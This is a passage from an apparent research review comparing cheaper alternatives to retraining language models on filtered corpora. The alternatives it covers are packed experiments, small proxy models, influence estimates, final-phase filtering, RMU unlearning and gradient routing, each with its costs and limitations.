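To test independence with less compute, they start from a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B and train it for a few more steps on text, about 1 per cent of which comes from a single experiment. They then measure the outcomes of all ten experiments. They repeat this for each experiment and once more with all ten together. If the experiments are independent, each one changes only its own outcome.

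They checked that the test can detect interference by applying it to a case where they expected some. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant effect of one of their own experiments on another. This is good evidence against large interactions between pairs, but a test that uses only a few steps of training might miss effects that build up over a whole run.

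The evidence is weaker for removing text. Nine of the experiments changed or added text. Only the experiment on word-for-word completion was meant to remove text, and it is also the only one for which Bordt and Pawelczyk consider the test unsuitable. A probable reason is that the checkpoint has already trained on that text, so leaving it out of a few more steps reveals little.

Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend packing for experiments in which a small change to the data has a clear effect, and they warn against combining experiments on similar behaviour. Both conditions limit its use for grammar. By Dai and colleagues' counts, Patil and colleagues' 15 filters would together remove up to half of the corpus. The ten rarest targets make up only about 5 per cent of it, but several are closely related, such as three kinds of "herself" sentence. Packing would better suit unrelated rare constructions,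 such as "a beautiful five days" and "let alone".

### Small models in place of large ones

An experimenter can also remove the text from a small model's corpus and assume that a large model would respond the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this assumption in *Small-to-Large Generalization* by training models of several sizes on ten corpora. Six corpora each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and an algorithm selected the other four to suit particular tasks. They then measured each model's loss on six test sets and calculated how well the small models' losses matched those of a 760-million-parameter model across the ten corpora.

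Models with 57 million parameters generally matched it closely, although they took only 1/175 of the computation. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters and 1/370 of the computation, matched it well on four test sets but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test question answering.

The losses matched even on some tests where the small models did no better than chance. A change in training text can make the right answer more probable without making it the most probable answer. Experimenters who use small models should therefore measure probabilities as well as accuracy.

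These results may not carry over to narrow removals. A small model can rank ten very different corpora correctly and still respond differently from a large one when two corpora share 99 per cent of their text. Khaddaj and colleagues also found weaker agreement on individual test items than on averages, especially for SQuAD.

A close correlation between small and large models' results also doesn't show that effects are the same size in both. The correlation would be perfect even if every change were three times as large in the small model. In Briakou and colleagues' study of translation, for example, the smaller model would have correctly predicted the direction of the larger model's loss but greatly exaggerated its size.

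Khaddaj and colleagues also used small models to select training text for the 760-million-parameter model. The selected text was better than random text whichever model they used, but the advantage began to shrink once the selecting model used only a quarter of the large model's computation. Small models may therefore be enough to show whether some text matters, but choosing text precisely requires a larger one.

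### Influence estimates

Influence functions need no retraining. Dai and colleagues computed influence estimates for five models and 15 phenomena in 190 GPU-hours on L40S processors, which are less powerful than H100s. The retraining that tested the estimates took 30 times as many hours.

The retraining confirmed that the highest-ranked sentences matter more than random ones, but Dai and colleagues caution that it does not show the scores can predict how much damage a removal will do. Scores for single sentences can also miss redundant evidence.

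Khaddaj and colleagues tested how well a related method predicts the results of retraining image classifiers. They retrained classifiers on random subsets of the training data and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rank correlation was at most 0.21, where 1 would be perfect. Making the predictions with a classifier a thousand times smaller lowered it only to 0.19. Part of the shortfall comes from chance variation between training runs, which no method could predict, but such estimates cannot replace retraining when the size of the effect matters.

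They are more useful for deciding what to remove. An experimenter could rank the sentences for one phenomenon, then train five models without the top-ranked group and five without a matched random group. At 23 hours each, these ten runs would take about 230 GPU-hours.

### Removing text only from the end of training

Many developers finish pretraining with a shorter phase on selected text. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, this phase used 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens, so repeating only this phase would take about 1,400 GPU-hours, compared with 15,632 for all of pretraining.

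The problem with filtering only the final phase is that the model has already trained on most of the flagged text by then. If the flagged documents were of average length, 90 per cent of that text would remain in training.

O'Brien and colleagues tried different filters in the final phase of training, but every filtered model had also trained on filtered text in the main phase, so they did not test whether filtering only the final phase has any effect. That test would now take little compute, because they released the unfiltered model as it was before the final phase.

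Changing the data late in training is useful for studying what additional text does to a model that has already learned a lot. Banaei and colleagues inserted documents into a late stage of OLMo 2's training and measured their effect. But the results may depend on when the text is added. Bordt and Pawelczyk marked some training text with random noise and could detect the marks more easily when the text came late in training.

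### Unlearning after training

Machine unlearning needs only a little further training, so one full-corpus model could supply many approximate filtered models.

Rathi and Radford compared their filters with RMU, an unlearning method that trains the model further so that medical text produces meaningless internal activity, while activity on other text stays the same. At first, the RMU model predicted medical papers much worse than the filtered models did. When they trained it on medical text, its loss dropped sharply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually.

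At 1.8 billion parameters, the model unlearned with RMU needed two thirds as much medical text as the document-filtered model to catch up with the full-corpus model, and a thirteenth as much as the model trained with medical tokens removed. The unlearned model appeared to have less medical knowledge than a filtered model on the first test, but it relearned medicine faster. An experimenter would want a substitute to match the filtered model on both measures, but the unlearned model differed on both.

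A low score after unlearning also does not show that a model can't generalise to the target from related text, because unlearning methods lower performance on the target regardless of where the knowledge came from.

Existing pairs of filtered and full-corpus models can help improve these methods, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest using theirs as a test bed. Other researchers can also ask these models new questions about the removed biology without paying for another training run.

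### Confining the target to removable weights

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, prepares a model during training so that the target phenomenon can be removed later. The experimenter reserves some of the network's weights for the target. When the model trains on text labelled as containing the target, the program blocks updates to the other weights, which concentrates the learning in the reserved ones. Deleting the reserved weights after training should remove what the model learned from that text. Shilov and colleagues developed the method further in 2025 under the name selective gradient masking.

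In principle, one training run then provides both models for a comparison: the full-corpus model before the deletion and an approximate filtered model after it. If each target had its own set of weights, one run could replace several retraining runs.

Rathi and Radford note that methods that concentrate the target in reserved weights, then delete those weights, could work even with imperfect labels. Once the reserved weights specialise in the target, they may also store what the model learns from target text that the labels missed. This would help a developer remove dangerous knowledge, but it could mislead an experimenter, because the reserved weights might also store knowledge from related text, such as "a few days" when the target is "a beautiful five days". Deleting them would then remove indirect evidence as well as direct evidence, and the model would seem worse at generalising than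 one trained on a filtered corpus.

In gradient routing, the remaining weights develop alongside the reserved ones and may depend on them, so general damage could cause part of any drop in performance after the reserved weights are deleted. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with unlearning, not with gradient routing, so their results do not show how closely a gradient-routed model matches a filtered one. A direct test would train an ordinary filtered model on the same corpus and compare it with the gradient-routed model on the target and on unrelated tasks.

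### What still needs training from scratch

Retraining is necessary to find out whether a model can learn something from a corpus that lacks it. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis that includes work on filtered corpora, argues for the method on this basis. Influence estimates, late removal, unlearning and removable weights all involve a model that has trained on the target phenomenon. Packing and small models still train a model without the target, but use less compute.

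Retraining is also the only reliable way to find out whether two sources of evidence can replace each other.

Tests of the substitutes used fairly small models. Bordt and Pawelczyk combined experiments in single training runs, using models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Khaddaj and colleagues compared small language models with one of 760 million parameters, and Dai and colleagues checked influence estimates at 67 million.

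Briakou and colleagues trained models of up to 8 billion parameters in their removal experiments, and O'Brien and colleagues' 550-billion-token runs used over four times as much computation as those models. Training five seeds on the full corpus and five on one filtered corpus at the scale of O'Brien and colleagues' runs would take about 156,000 GPU-hours, 27 times as many as Dai and colleagues' 275 models took in total. Experimenters have usually trained only one model per corpus at such sizes. Petty and colleagues trained five seeds per corpus in their study of code, but their models had 374 million parameters.
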